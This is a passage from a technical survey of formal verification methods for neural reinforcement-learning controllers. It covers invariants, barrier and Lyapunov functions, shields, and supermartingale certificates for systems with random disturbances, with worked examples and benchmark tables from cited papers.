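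The choice of directions decides whether the method works. In a cruise-control task, a network accelerates or brakes a car that follows another car travelling at 28 metres per second. Bacci and colleagues tried three shapes:

- Rectangles were too coarse. They included states in which the distance between the cars was zero.
- Octagons tracked the distance well enough to exclude a crash, but they also tracked the cars' positions, which grow forever, so new states kept appearing.
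- A custom shape kept the distance and ignored the absolute position. It gave a proof.

The benchmarks were cruise control, cart-pole and a bouncing ball. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 32 each for the bouncing ball.

A proof of safety does not show that the car follows well. As Bacci and colleagues point out, a controller that always brakes never hits the car in front.

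### Learning an invariant from counterexamples

Lechner and colleagues train a second neural network, g, to describe the invariant. The candidate set I contains the states where g(x) ≥ 0. The search runs as a loop:

1. Train g to be non-negative at sampled initial states and negative at sampled unsafe ones.
2. Use a solver to look for a state in I whose next state is outside I, an initial state outside I, or an unsafe state inside I.
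3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If the solver shows that none exists, I is a safe invariant.

The proof comes from the solver's answer in step 4, which covers every state, while samples only guide the search. If the solver is correct, a poorly trained g cannot produce a false proof, though it can waste time.

The policies that Lechner and colleagues verify are Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights at random at each step. Normally distributed weights can take any value, so there is usually a small chance of an unsafe action. The method therefore restricts each weight to an interval around its mean and discards any draw outside it. The proof covers every choice of weights within the intervals.

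Each policy had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. The table gives times for the version that also used simulated runs to label the first training states. "Later layers" means that only the weights after the first layer were random.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons in g | Time, later layers random | Time, all layers random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 12 | 760 s | 96 s |
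| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 12 | 40 s | 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | 32 | 154 s | 225 s |

The times are not directly comparable because the proofs cover weight intervals of different widths. Without retraining on counterexamples, the first candidate was a valid invariant in only one of the six cases.

The collision task also shows why readers should check the sets in a proof. The initial and unsafe sets printed in the paper's appendix overlap, so no safe invariant can exist for them. The crash condition probably contains a misprint, since it should place the intruder next to the agent, not at its starting distance. With the corrected set, proving safety for a few steps would prove it for all time, because the intruder moves one unit closer at each step and never returns.

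### Proving a simpler program instead

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a short program that imitates the network and prove that program safe, instead of analysing the network itself. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program is u = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

The proof uses a barrier function, which separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Here it is a polynomial E with these properties:

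- E(s) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- E(s) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) for every step from s to s′.

E starts at or below 0 and never increases, so the system never leaves the set where E(s) ≤ 0, which is therefore an invariant.

If the method cannot prove one program safe from all initial states, it proves the program safe from a smaller region, picks an initial state that is still uncovered and looks for another program that is safe from there. The final controller runs the program whose invariant contains the current state.

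The network still does most of the driving. At each step, a shield uses the model to predict where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state is inside the invariant, the system takes that action, and otherwise it takes the program's. The proof therefore applies to the network with its shield, and the network alone may still be unsafe. Zhu and colleagues tested each network in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps:

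| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Time to find the program and proof | Unsafe runs without shield | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 240, 200 | 1,107 s | 60 | 65 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 300, 200 | 998 s | 47 | 1,799 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 500, 400, 300 | 1,217 s | 40 | 1,080 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 240, 200 | 618 s | 371 | 93,703 |

The shield prevented all the unsafe runs. Across the 15 systems Zhu and colleagues tested, the search took between 41 and 1,217 seconds. The solver analyzes only the program, so the network's size has little effect on the proof. When they lengthened the pole in a cart-pole system whose network had layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, finding a new shield took 239 seconds.

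### Staying and arriving

Invariants and barrier functions prove that the system stays out of the unsafe set, but not that it reaches a target. Engineers use a Lyapunov function V to prove that the system reaches the target. V is never negative and decreases as the system moves toward the target.

In the first example, take V(x) = |x| and a target from −0.25 to 0.25. Outside the target, V falls by at least 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.025 per step, so a run that starts within 1 of 0 reaches the target in at most 30 steps. This bound is loose, since the true worst case is 4 steps. The target is also invariant because 0.25 is more than 0.2, so the system stays there.

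A proof that runs reach the target requires V to fall by at least some fixed amount ε > 0 at each step outside the target, such as the 0.025 above. If the target is instead the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, V still decreases at every step outside it, but there is no such ε. Under a constant disturbance of 0.1, a run that starts at 1 passes through 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and so on, getting ever closer to 0.2 without reaching it.

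The conditions combine as follows, with each row adding to the one above:

| Condition | What it proves |
|---|---|
| I is a safe invariant | G ¬unsafe |
| V falls by at least ε per step everywhere in I outside the target | G ¬unsafe ∧ GF target |
| One step from any state of I in the target stays in the target | G ¬unsafe ∧ FG target |

The middle row proves recurrence: the system must return whenever it leaves the target, because V cannot fall by ε forever without becoming negative. The last row proves the strict form of reach-avoid-stay, in which the system never leaves the target after first entering it. If the target is not invariant, as when a cart can enter it too fast to stay inside, the engineer can prove that the system reaches a smaller invariant set within the target.

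Lechner and colleagues include collision avoidance among their tasks because the system can stay safe there without returning to any particular set of states. An invariant is enough to prove safety, and there is no target set to which a Lyapunov function could show convergence.

### What sizes have proofs?

For proofs that cover all time, the largest cases in these papers are:

| Work | State variables | Hidden neurons in the policy | What the proof covers |
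|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | 3 | 16 | The network, with restricted weights |
| Bacci and colleagues | 6 (cruise control) | 128 | The network |
| Zhu and colleagues | 18 | 440 | The network with its shield |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4 (cart-pole) | 2,100 | The network with its shield |

Direct proofs about a neural network cover only systems with few state variables and networks with at most 128 neurons. To handle larger systems, Zhu and colleagues verify a simpler program instead of the network, and Wu and colleagues reach 12 state variables with a proof that covers only 15 steps.

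These results date from 2019 to 2024. Solvers for neural networks have improved since, but it is hard to say how far that has moved the limit for infinite runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that proofs about a policy and its environment together still have no standard benchmarks, and that scale remains the main obstacle. Its comparison of run times covers only single decisions, such as whether a network might choose "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. A proof about one decision doesn't show what happens over a run. The survey also points to work from 2024 and 2025 on checking learned Lyapunov and barrier functions. There is no agreed record for the largest neural controller with a proof for all time.

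Grid methods reach their limit even earlier. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, tested theirs on systems with up to five state variables. With 100 cells per variable, a uniform grid for five variables has 10 billion cells, so their method starts with a coarser grid and splits only the cells it cannot classify. It finds the states from which some controller can succeed, but does not check a given network.

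### Solver errors and rounding

A verification method is sound if every claim it proves is true of the model. Several common shortcuts break this.

Checking only the grid points leaves out the states between them. Tabbara and colleagues warn that standard grid methods ignore the resulting error, and that computed viability kernels can include unsafe states. Their method simulates one step from the centre of each cell and enlarges the result to cover one step from anywhere in the cell. The enlargement is the cell's radius times a limit on how much one step can stretch the distance between two states.

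Sampling is faster than exact methods but incomplete. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map the inputs on which a network acts unsafely. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method took 0.3 seconds, found 90.5% of the unsafe region and had an error of 0.06%. Even an error that small can invalidate an induction proof, because the system repeatedly takes new steps from the set.

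Even an exact method runs on a computer that rounds numbers. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 has no margin for rounding error, since x = 0.2 and w = 0.1 give a next state of exactly 0.2. If each step can be wrong by a millionth, the smallest invariant interval extends to 0.200002. Choosing c = 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.05, which covers any realistic rounding error.

The encoding of the network can also be wrong. Bacci and colleagues' MILP contains a constant M that must be larger than any value a neuron can take. If the engineer sets M too low, the encoding omits some of the network's behaviour, and the resulting proof may be invalid.

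### When the model is wrong

Every proof in this section is about a model. If the true coefficient in the first example is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the controlled system becomes x′ = 0.6x + w, and the smallest invariant interval extends to 0.25. If the coefficient is 1.7, the system becomes x′ = x + w, and no bounded interval is invariant. An engineer who knows only that the coefficient is between 1.1 and 1.3 can still prove safety by checking the worst case, 1.3.

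Published models often simplify more than this. Lechner and colleagues replace the sine in the pendulum equation with straight lines so that a MILP solver can handle it. Near the upright position, their formula gives 2θ/π where the true value is about θ, so the effect of gravity on a real pendulum is about 57% stronger than in the model. Wu and colleagues approximate the vehicles with neural networks, each with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons, and prove safety for those networks. Neither proof applies to the original system unless someone also bounds the difference between the system and its model and includes it as a disturbance.

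The proof is only as reliable as its bound on the disturbance, which may be an estimate. Zhu and colleagues assume they can find tight limits by fitting a normal distribution to observations. But if the disturbance really is normal, it will sometimes exceed any finite bound. No bounded interval in the example is then invariant, and an engineer can at best prove a bound on the probability of leaving the interval.

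A similar problem is that a system may leave the set between samples. Zhu and colleagues model a continuous system in steps of 0.01 seconds, using Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. Their proof covers only the modelled states at the sample times. A pendulum that turns at up to 90 degrees per second can move 0.9 degrees between samples, so a proof about the angle needs at least that much margin. Lechner and colleagues use steps of 0.05 seconds and limit their pendulum to 2 radians per second, so it can move 0.1 radians between samples, a ninth of the way from upright to the unsafe angle.

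### Failure to find a certificate

A certificate is the set or function used in the proof, such as an invariant, a barrier function or a Lyapunov function. A policy may still be safe even if a search for a certificate fails.

In Zhu and colleagues' pendulum example, the search for an invariant had found nothing after two hours with polynomials of degree 2, but succeeded in 22.6 seconds with degree 4. A higher degree doesn't always help, because it also makes the search harder. For the platoon of eight cars, the search took 173 seconds with degree 2 and 540 seconds with degree 4, and it timed out with degree 8.

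Sometimes a safe system has no certificate of the chosen kind. In the first example, x can move from 0 to any value y between −0.1 and 0.1 in one step, and from y back to 0 in the next. A barrier function that never increases must therefore have the same value at 0 and at y. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it cannot separate safe states from unsafe ones. E(x) = x² − 0.25 proves the system safe under a weaker condition, which requires only that if E is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step. Zhu and colleagues use the stricter condition because it lets them apply efficient convex solvers.

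The labels that tools print can be misleading. Lechner and colleagues' algorithm returns "Unsafe" when it runs out of time, but this only means "not proved", since they leave proving a policy unsafe to future work. Bacci and colleagues' method reports an inconclusive result when its computed sets touch the unsafe region, because the overlap may consist of states that the system cannot reach.

A counterexample from the solver also does not necessarily mean that the policy is unsafe. If the candidate invariant in the first example is the interval from −0.15 to 0.15, the solver can report that x = 0.15 leads to 0.175, which rules out the candidate even though the system is safe. To show that a policy is unsafe, the engineer needs a run from an initial state to an unsafe one, such as the 26-step run of the system with the weak actuator.

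## What can be proved for continuous systems with random disturbances?

Proving an invariant requires a known limit on the disturbance, and Gaussian noise has no limit. Engineers can still prove lower bounds on satisfaction probabilities by using functions whose values decrease on average instead of at every step. For some specifications, though, the satisfaction probability is 0, so no positive lower bound exists.

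### Millions of steps inside, but not forever

In the system x′ = 0.5x + w, w is now Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, drawn independently at each step. The specification is G(|x| ≤ 1).

From x = 1, the next state is 0.5 + w, so the system leaves the interval only if w exceeds five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. No other state in the interval has a higher chance of leaving, so the expected exit time is more than 3 million steps.

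The chance of leaving is also never 0. Even at x = 0, a push of at least ten standard deviations has probability 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The risk at every step is at least that high, so the satisfaction probability is 0. The probability of satisfying FG(|x| ≤ 1) is also 0, because the system will leave again after every return. The noise can carry the system out whatever the controller does, so a better controller wouldn't help.

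Testing would not realistically reveal this. A run that starts at 0 is outside the interval at any given step with probability below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the expected exit time is over 10¹⁷ steps, or more than 30 million years at 100 steps per second.

An engineer who wants a provable specification has three options:

- **Assume bounded noise.** If w never exceeds 0.5 in size, the interval is invariant and G(|x| ≤ 1) always holds. The limit needs a physical reason, such as the maximum force of a motor. Cutting off a fitted Gaussian at five standard deviations is not one, because a real Gaussian has a 44% chance of exceeding that limit at least once in a million steps.
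- **Set a long finite horizon.** Starting from 0, the system stays inside for a million steps with a failure probability below 5 × 10⁻¹². This suits equipment with a known service life.
- **Ask for recurrence.** The system returns to |x| ≤ 0.2 infinitely often with probability 1. This suits tasks where a rare excursion does no lasting harm.

### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never more than its current value. A gambler's wealth is a supermartingale if every game is fair or favours the casino.

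Suppose the gambler starts with 1 coin and cannot go into debt. The chance of ever holding 100 coins is then at most 1 in 100. In general, if M is a supermartingale that is never negative,

Pr(M ever reaches λ) ≤ M₀/λ.

This is Ville's inequality. If the gambler stops playing on first reaching λ, the expected wealth at any time is at most M₀. If the gambler has reached λ by that time with probability q, the expected wealth is at least λq, since wealth is never negative. So q is at most M₀/λ. This bound is the same at every time, so it holds over an infinite run.

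To prove that a system stays safe forever with probability at least p, an engineer looks for a nonnegative function V of the state that is at most 1 on initial states, is at least 1/(1 − p) on unsafe states, and does not increase in expectation from any state where it is below 1/(1 − p). V is the counterpart of a barrier function for systems with random disturbances. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 1 − p.

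In the Gaussian example, no such V exists for any p above 0, because it would prove a positive probability of staying forever. For instance, V = x² fails at x = 0, where V is 0 but its expected next value is 0.01.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Reach-avoid is easier to prove because V only has to fall until the system arrives. Žikelić and colleagues define a reach-avoid supermartingale for a probability p below 1 as a continuous function V with these properties:

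- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- For some fixed ε > 0, the expected next value is at most V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 on unsafe states.

If such a V exists, every initial state has a reach-avoid probability of at least p. To prove this, we stop a run as soon as it enters the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). Until then V is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. The run also cannot continue forever, because V would fall by ε in expectation at every step and eventually become negative. The expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε. So with probability at least p, the run enters the target before V reaches 1/(1 − p), and therefore before it enters an unsafe state.

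In the Gaussian example, let the target be |x| ≤ 0.2, the initial states |x| ≤ 0.3, and the unsafe states |x| ≥ 1. Three candidates give very different results:

| V(x) | Value at the unsafe boundary | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|
| (x/0.3)² | 11.1 | 0.91 |
| (x/0.3)⁴ | 123 | 0.992 |
| (x/0.3)⁶ | 1,372 | None, because V rises in expectation just outside the target |

The true failure probability is below one in a trillion. The system and controller are the same in both cases, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.992 comes only from the choice of certificate.

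The definition doesn't allow p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. Without unsafe states, the same conditions prove that the system reaches the target with probability 1.

### Training a certificate and checking it

For a neural policy, Žikelić and colleagues represent V by a second neural network, whose output layer produces only positive values. They first train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. They then train both networks together on a loss that measures how much V violates the conditions at sampled states. They estimate each expected value in this loss from 16 random next states. As with the learned invariants for deterministic systems, a verifier searches for counterexamples and adds them to the training data.

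The verifier has to cover every state, so it uses a grid in which each state is within a distance τ of some grid point. It also uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Write L_f, L_π and L_V for the constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. The verifier checks at each relevant grid point that

expected next value of V < V − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

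The margin τK covers the states between grid points. Moving a distance τ from a grid point changes the action by at most L_π τ and the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The expected next value of V therefore changes by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ, while V at the current state changes by at most L_V τ. Together these changes are at most τK. If L_f = 1, L_π = 4 and L_V = 10, then K is 60, and the margin for a grid with τ = 0.001 is 0.06.

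The expected value also needs an upper bound, because no formula gives it exactly for a neural network. The verifier divides the possible noise values into small cells, bounds the largest value V can take for each cell, and weights these bounds by the cells' probabilities.

### Certified probabilities on three small tasks

Žikelić and colleagues tested three systems with two state variables each. The policies and certificates had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The table also includes a simpler method, which trains a certificate only for reaching the target and then derives its implications for safety.

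| Task | Simpler method | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | No proof | 90.4% |

The paper gives no simulated success rates for these policies, but its equations show what a policy could achieve on the linear system. Every initial state is within 0.05 of the target, and a moderate control input moves the system into the target in one step, whatever the noise, so a policy that applies it succeeds with probability 1. The certified probability is 6.7 percentage points lower, which could reflect a loose proof more than a poor policy. On the pendulum task, 44% of the initial region already lies inside the target, so runs from there succeed at step 0.

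Another experiment by Žikelić and colleagues is closer to evaluating a finished policy. They trained policies for only a fifth as long, kept them fixed, and tried to find a certificate for each, but found none on any of the three tasks. When the method could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the fixed policies were bad, and the certificates it did find apply only to the retrained policies.

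The certified policy also differs from the one used in ordinary training, which adds Gaussian noise to its actions to explore. The certificate covers the policy without this noise.

### Flatter certificates for higher probabilities

Certifying a high probability of safety requires a steep V. If the initial and unsafe states are a distance of 1 apart, V must rise from 1 to a million over that distance to certify a probability of 0.999999. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 999,999, so the grid must be extremely fine.

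*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* trains the logarithm of the certificate instead. The new function V must be at most 0 on initial states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on unsafe ones, which is only 13.8 for p = 0.999999. The condition on each step becomes

log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(x) − ε.

If V meets these conditions, exp(V) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the guarantee is the same. The verifier can use a coarser grid because its margin depends on the slope of V, not on the much steeper slope of exp(V). In the paper's worked example for p = 0.9999, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, so with two state variables it has at least 3,600 times fewer points.

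The same paper tightens the upper bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants. A common method multiplies the largest effect of each layer, even when those effects involve different neurons and cannot combine. For a small example network, this gives a bound of 10. Weighting each neuron by its effect on the output lowers the bound to 6, and using the fact that the activation function partly acts like the identity lowers it to 4.

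Together, the two changes had a large effect in tests on systems with two state variables. The experiments covered thresholds from 0.8 to 0.999999 and used ten random seeds. A threshold counts as proved here if at least eight of the ten seeds produced a proof within 30 minutes.

| Task | Highest threshold, neither change | Highest threshold, both changes | Average time for 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
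| Linear system | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | None | 0.999999 | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 0.8 | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 | 0.999999 | 137 s |

To support a claim of 0.999999 by testing, with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3 million successful runs without a failure.

These networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, more than in the direct proofs for deterministic systems. The verifier can handle them because it bounds each network's output and slope instead of encoding every neuron in a solver. Here too, the method may change the policy while it searches. In further tests, it started from policies trained by four other reinforcement learning algorithms and usually reached 0.999999 within a few minutes, although at least three of the ten seeds timed out on some combinations of task and settings.

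### Certified against simulated probabilities

In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) use a separate function for each number of steps remaining. R(x, i) is a lower estimate of the probability that a run from x succeeds within i steps. The true probability is 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe set. Elsewhere, it is 0 if no steps remain, and otherwise it equals the expected probability of success from the next state with i − 1 steps left.

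Each R(x, i) is a polynomial, which can't be exactly 1 on one region and exactly 0 on another. The conditions therefore allow small errors, and the final bound subtracts them. A convex solver finds the polynomials that give the highest bound. It proves each inequality by writing an expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. A bound for a finite number of steps also holds for an infinite run, because a run that has succeeded stays successful.

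Mazouz and colleagues report both certified and simulated probabilities:

| System | State variables | Certified | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction map | 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Linearised aircraft | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Temperatures of two rooms | 2 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Temperatures of three rooms | 3 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For the contraction map, the simulated figure comes from 1,000 runs of 100 steps, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.95 to 0.97. The certified value lies at the edge of that interval. It also holds for the worst initial state, whereas a simulated rate usually averages over initial states. Little of the remaining gap between the two values can therefore be attributed to the certificate.

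These systems have linear or polynomial dynamics and no neural controllers, so they are simpler than systems with neural policies. The three-room certificate still took about 100 minutes to compute.

Using one polynomial per step keeps each polynomial simple. For the aircraft, polynomials of degree 6 certified a probability of 0.98 in about 70 seconds. The paper also presents a version with a single polynomial for all steps, but as printed, its conditions don't require any progress toward the target. For example, if a system never moves from a safe state outside the target, setting R to 1 at that state meets every condition and gives a certified probability of 1, although the system never reaches the target. The time-varying version rules this out by requiring R to be close to 0 outside the target when no steps remain.

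A learned value function is not necessarily a certificate. Pan and colleagues describe a discounted value that is 1 in the target, 0 in the unsafe set and γ times the expected next value elsewhere. Its exact solution is a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, but often a weak one. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.99 and takes 200 steps each time, the value for γ = 0.99 is about 0.13. A network trained to approximate this value may overestimate or underestimate it, so its output is not a proven bound until someone checks the certificate conditions at every state.

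### One condition that forces visits to recur

Ranking functions can also prove recurrence. Suppose V is never negative and, for some ε > 0,

- at every state outside the accepting set, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε;
- at every accepting state, the expected next value is finite.

The system then visits the accepting set infinitely often with probability 1. From any state outside the set, V cannot keep falling by ε in expectation, so the system reaches the set with probability 1. V may jump up after a visit, but it is still finite, so the same argument applies again after every visit. Each next visit follows from a known result on ranking supermartingales, which Žikelić and colleagues also use to show that their runs stop.

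In the Gaussian example, let V = x² and let |x| ≤ 0.2 be the accepting set. The expected next value of V is 0.25x² + 0.01, so V falls on average by 0.75x² − 0.01, which is at least 0.02 outside the accepting set. From x = 1, the expected time to the next visit is therefore at most 1/0.02 = 50 steps. From an accepting state, the expected next value of V is at most 0.02, so the expected time to the next visit is at most 2 steps. This proves that the system satisfies GF(|x| ≤ 0.2) with probability 1, even though it satisfies FG(|x| ≤ 1) with probability 0.

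For tasks with several goals, V also depends on the automaton's state. Suppose a robot on a line has to keep visiting x ≥ 10 and x ≤ 0. It moves 1 unit per step toward its current goal, plus noise between −0.5 and 0.5 with mean 0, and switches goals on arrival. Let V be 11.5 − x when the robot is heading right and x + 1.5 when it is heading left. V falls by 1 in expectation on each step toward a goal and is at most 13 after each switch. The robot therefore reaches its current goal infinitely often, and since the goals alternate, it satisfies GF(x ≥ 10) ∧ GF(x ≤ 0) with probability 1.

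### A stricter condition for staying

Proving persistence also requires a condition inside the target. Bounding the chance of leaving at each step is not enough, because even a 1% chance, repeated over infinitely many steps in the target, produces infinitely many exits.

FG target holds with probability 1 if V is never negative, never rises in expectation at any state, and falls by at least ε in expectation at every state outside the target. V starts at V(x₀) and cannot become negative, and each step outside the target lowers V by at least ε in expectation, so the expected number of such steps over the whole infinite run is at most V(x₀)/ε. With probability 1, then, the run has only finitely many steps outside the target, which is what FG target requires.

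No V can meet this condition for the Gaussian example and the target |x| ≤ 1, because the system leaves the target infinitely often. The condition can be met if the noise shrinks near the target. One example is x′ = (0.5 + w)x, with the same Gaussian w, which is unbounded but has no effect at x = 0. With V = |x|, the expected next value is at most 0.51|x|, so V never rises in expectation and falls by an average of at least 0.49 per step outside the target. From x = 10, the system spends at most about 20 steps outside the target on average before it stays there permanently.

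In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour and colleagues (2023) train neural policies together with certificates called stabilising ranking supermartingales. They aim for persistence with probability 1, even for target sets that the system can leave after entering.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) combine recurrence and persistence in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*. They use Streett conditions, which consist of pairs of state sets (A, B). A run meets the condition for a pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. Their certificate requires a V that is never negative and satisfies

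E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε·[x is in A] + M·[x is in B],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and M is some fixed number. If a run visits B only finitely often, V receives only finitely many increases, so it can pay for only finitely many visits to A.

Both earlier conditions are special cases. Taking A as the non-accepting states and B as the accepting ones gives recurrence, with a fixed limit on how much V can rise. Taking A as the states outside the target and leaving B empty gives persistence. Every LTL formula can be translated into a deterministic automaton whose acceptance condition is a list of such pairs, so a certificate for each pair, defined on the product of the system and the automaton, proves that the system satisfies the formula with probability 1.

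These certificates are harder to find than to check by hand in an example. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* notes that Abate, Giacobbe and Roy made restrictive assumptions to get a practical algorithm.

### What the proofs assume about noise

All these proofs assume that the engineer knows the distribution of the noise and that each draw is independent of the past. Wind often violates the independence assumption because a gust lasts for many steps. The engineer can include the gust's strength in the state, but this adds a dimension.

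An error in the assumed size of the noise can also invalidate a certificate. In the Gaussian example, the function (x/0.3)⁴ is still a valid certificate if the true standard deviation is 0.12 instead of 0.1. At 0.13, its expected value rises just outside the target, so the proof of 0.992 fails.

The neural methods also assume that the system stays within the bounded region covered by the grid. Pan and colleagues describe this assumption as widely used and note that, without it, the analysis needs extra rules for states outside the region. The assumption does not hold automatically. In Žikelić and colleagues' linear system, the printed equations allow a full push from one corner to move the state from 1.5, the edge of the region, to about 2. The policy has to prevent such moves, or the model has to treat leaving the region as a failure.

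The proofs reach only a few dimensions:

| Certificate | Noise in the experiments | State variables | Highest certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural reach-avoid supermartingale | Bounded | 2 | 0.967 |
| Neural logarithmic version | Bounded | 2 | 0.999999 |
| Neural logarithmic version | Bounded | 3 | 0.999999 on one task, 0.9999 on another |
| Neural logarithmic version | Bounded | 4 | 0.9999, for 5 of 10 seeds |
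| Time-varying polynomials, no neural policy | Gaussian | 3 | 0.99 |

The neural methods slow down as dimension increases because they rely on a grid, and the polynomial method slows down because its number of terms grows quickly. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, put the usual limit for grid-based reachability methods at four or five state variables. They train a neural network to approximate the highest achievable reach-avoid probability within a fixed time, and apply it to a drifting car with eight variables, including time. The network's values agree with simulated runs, but they are estimates, not certified lower bounds.
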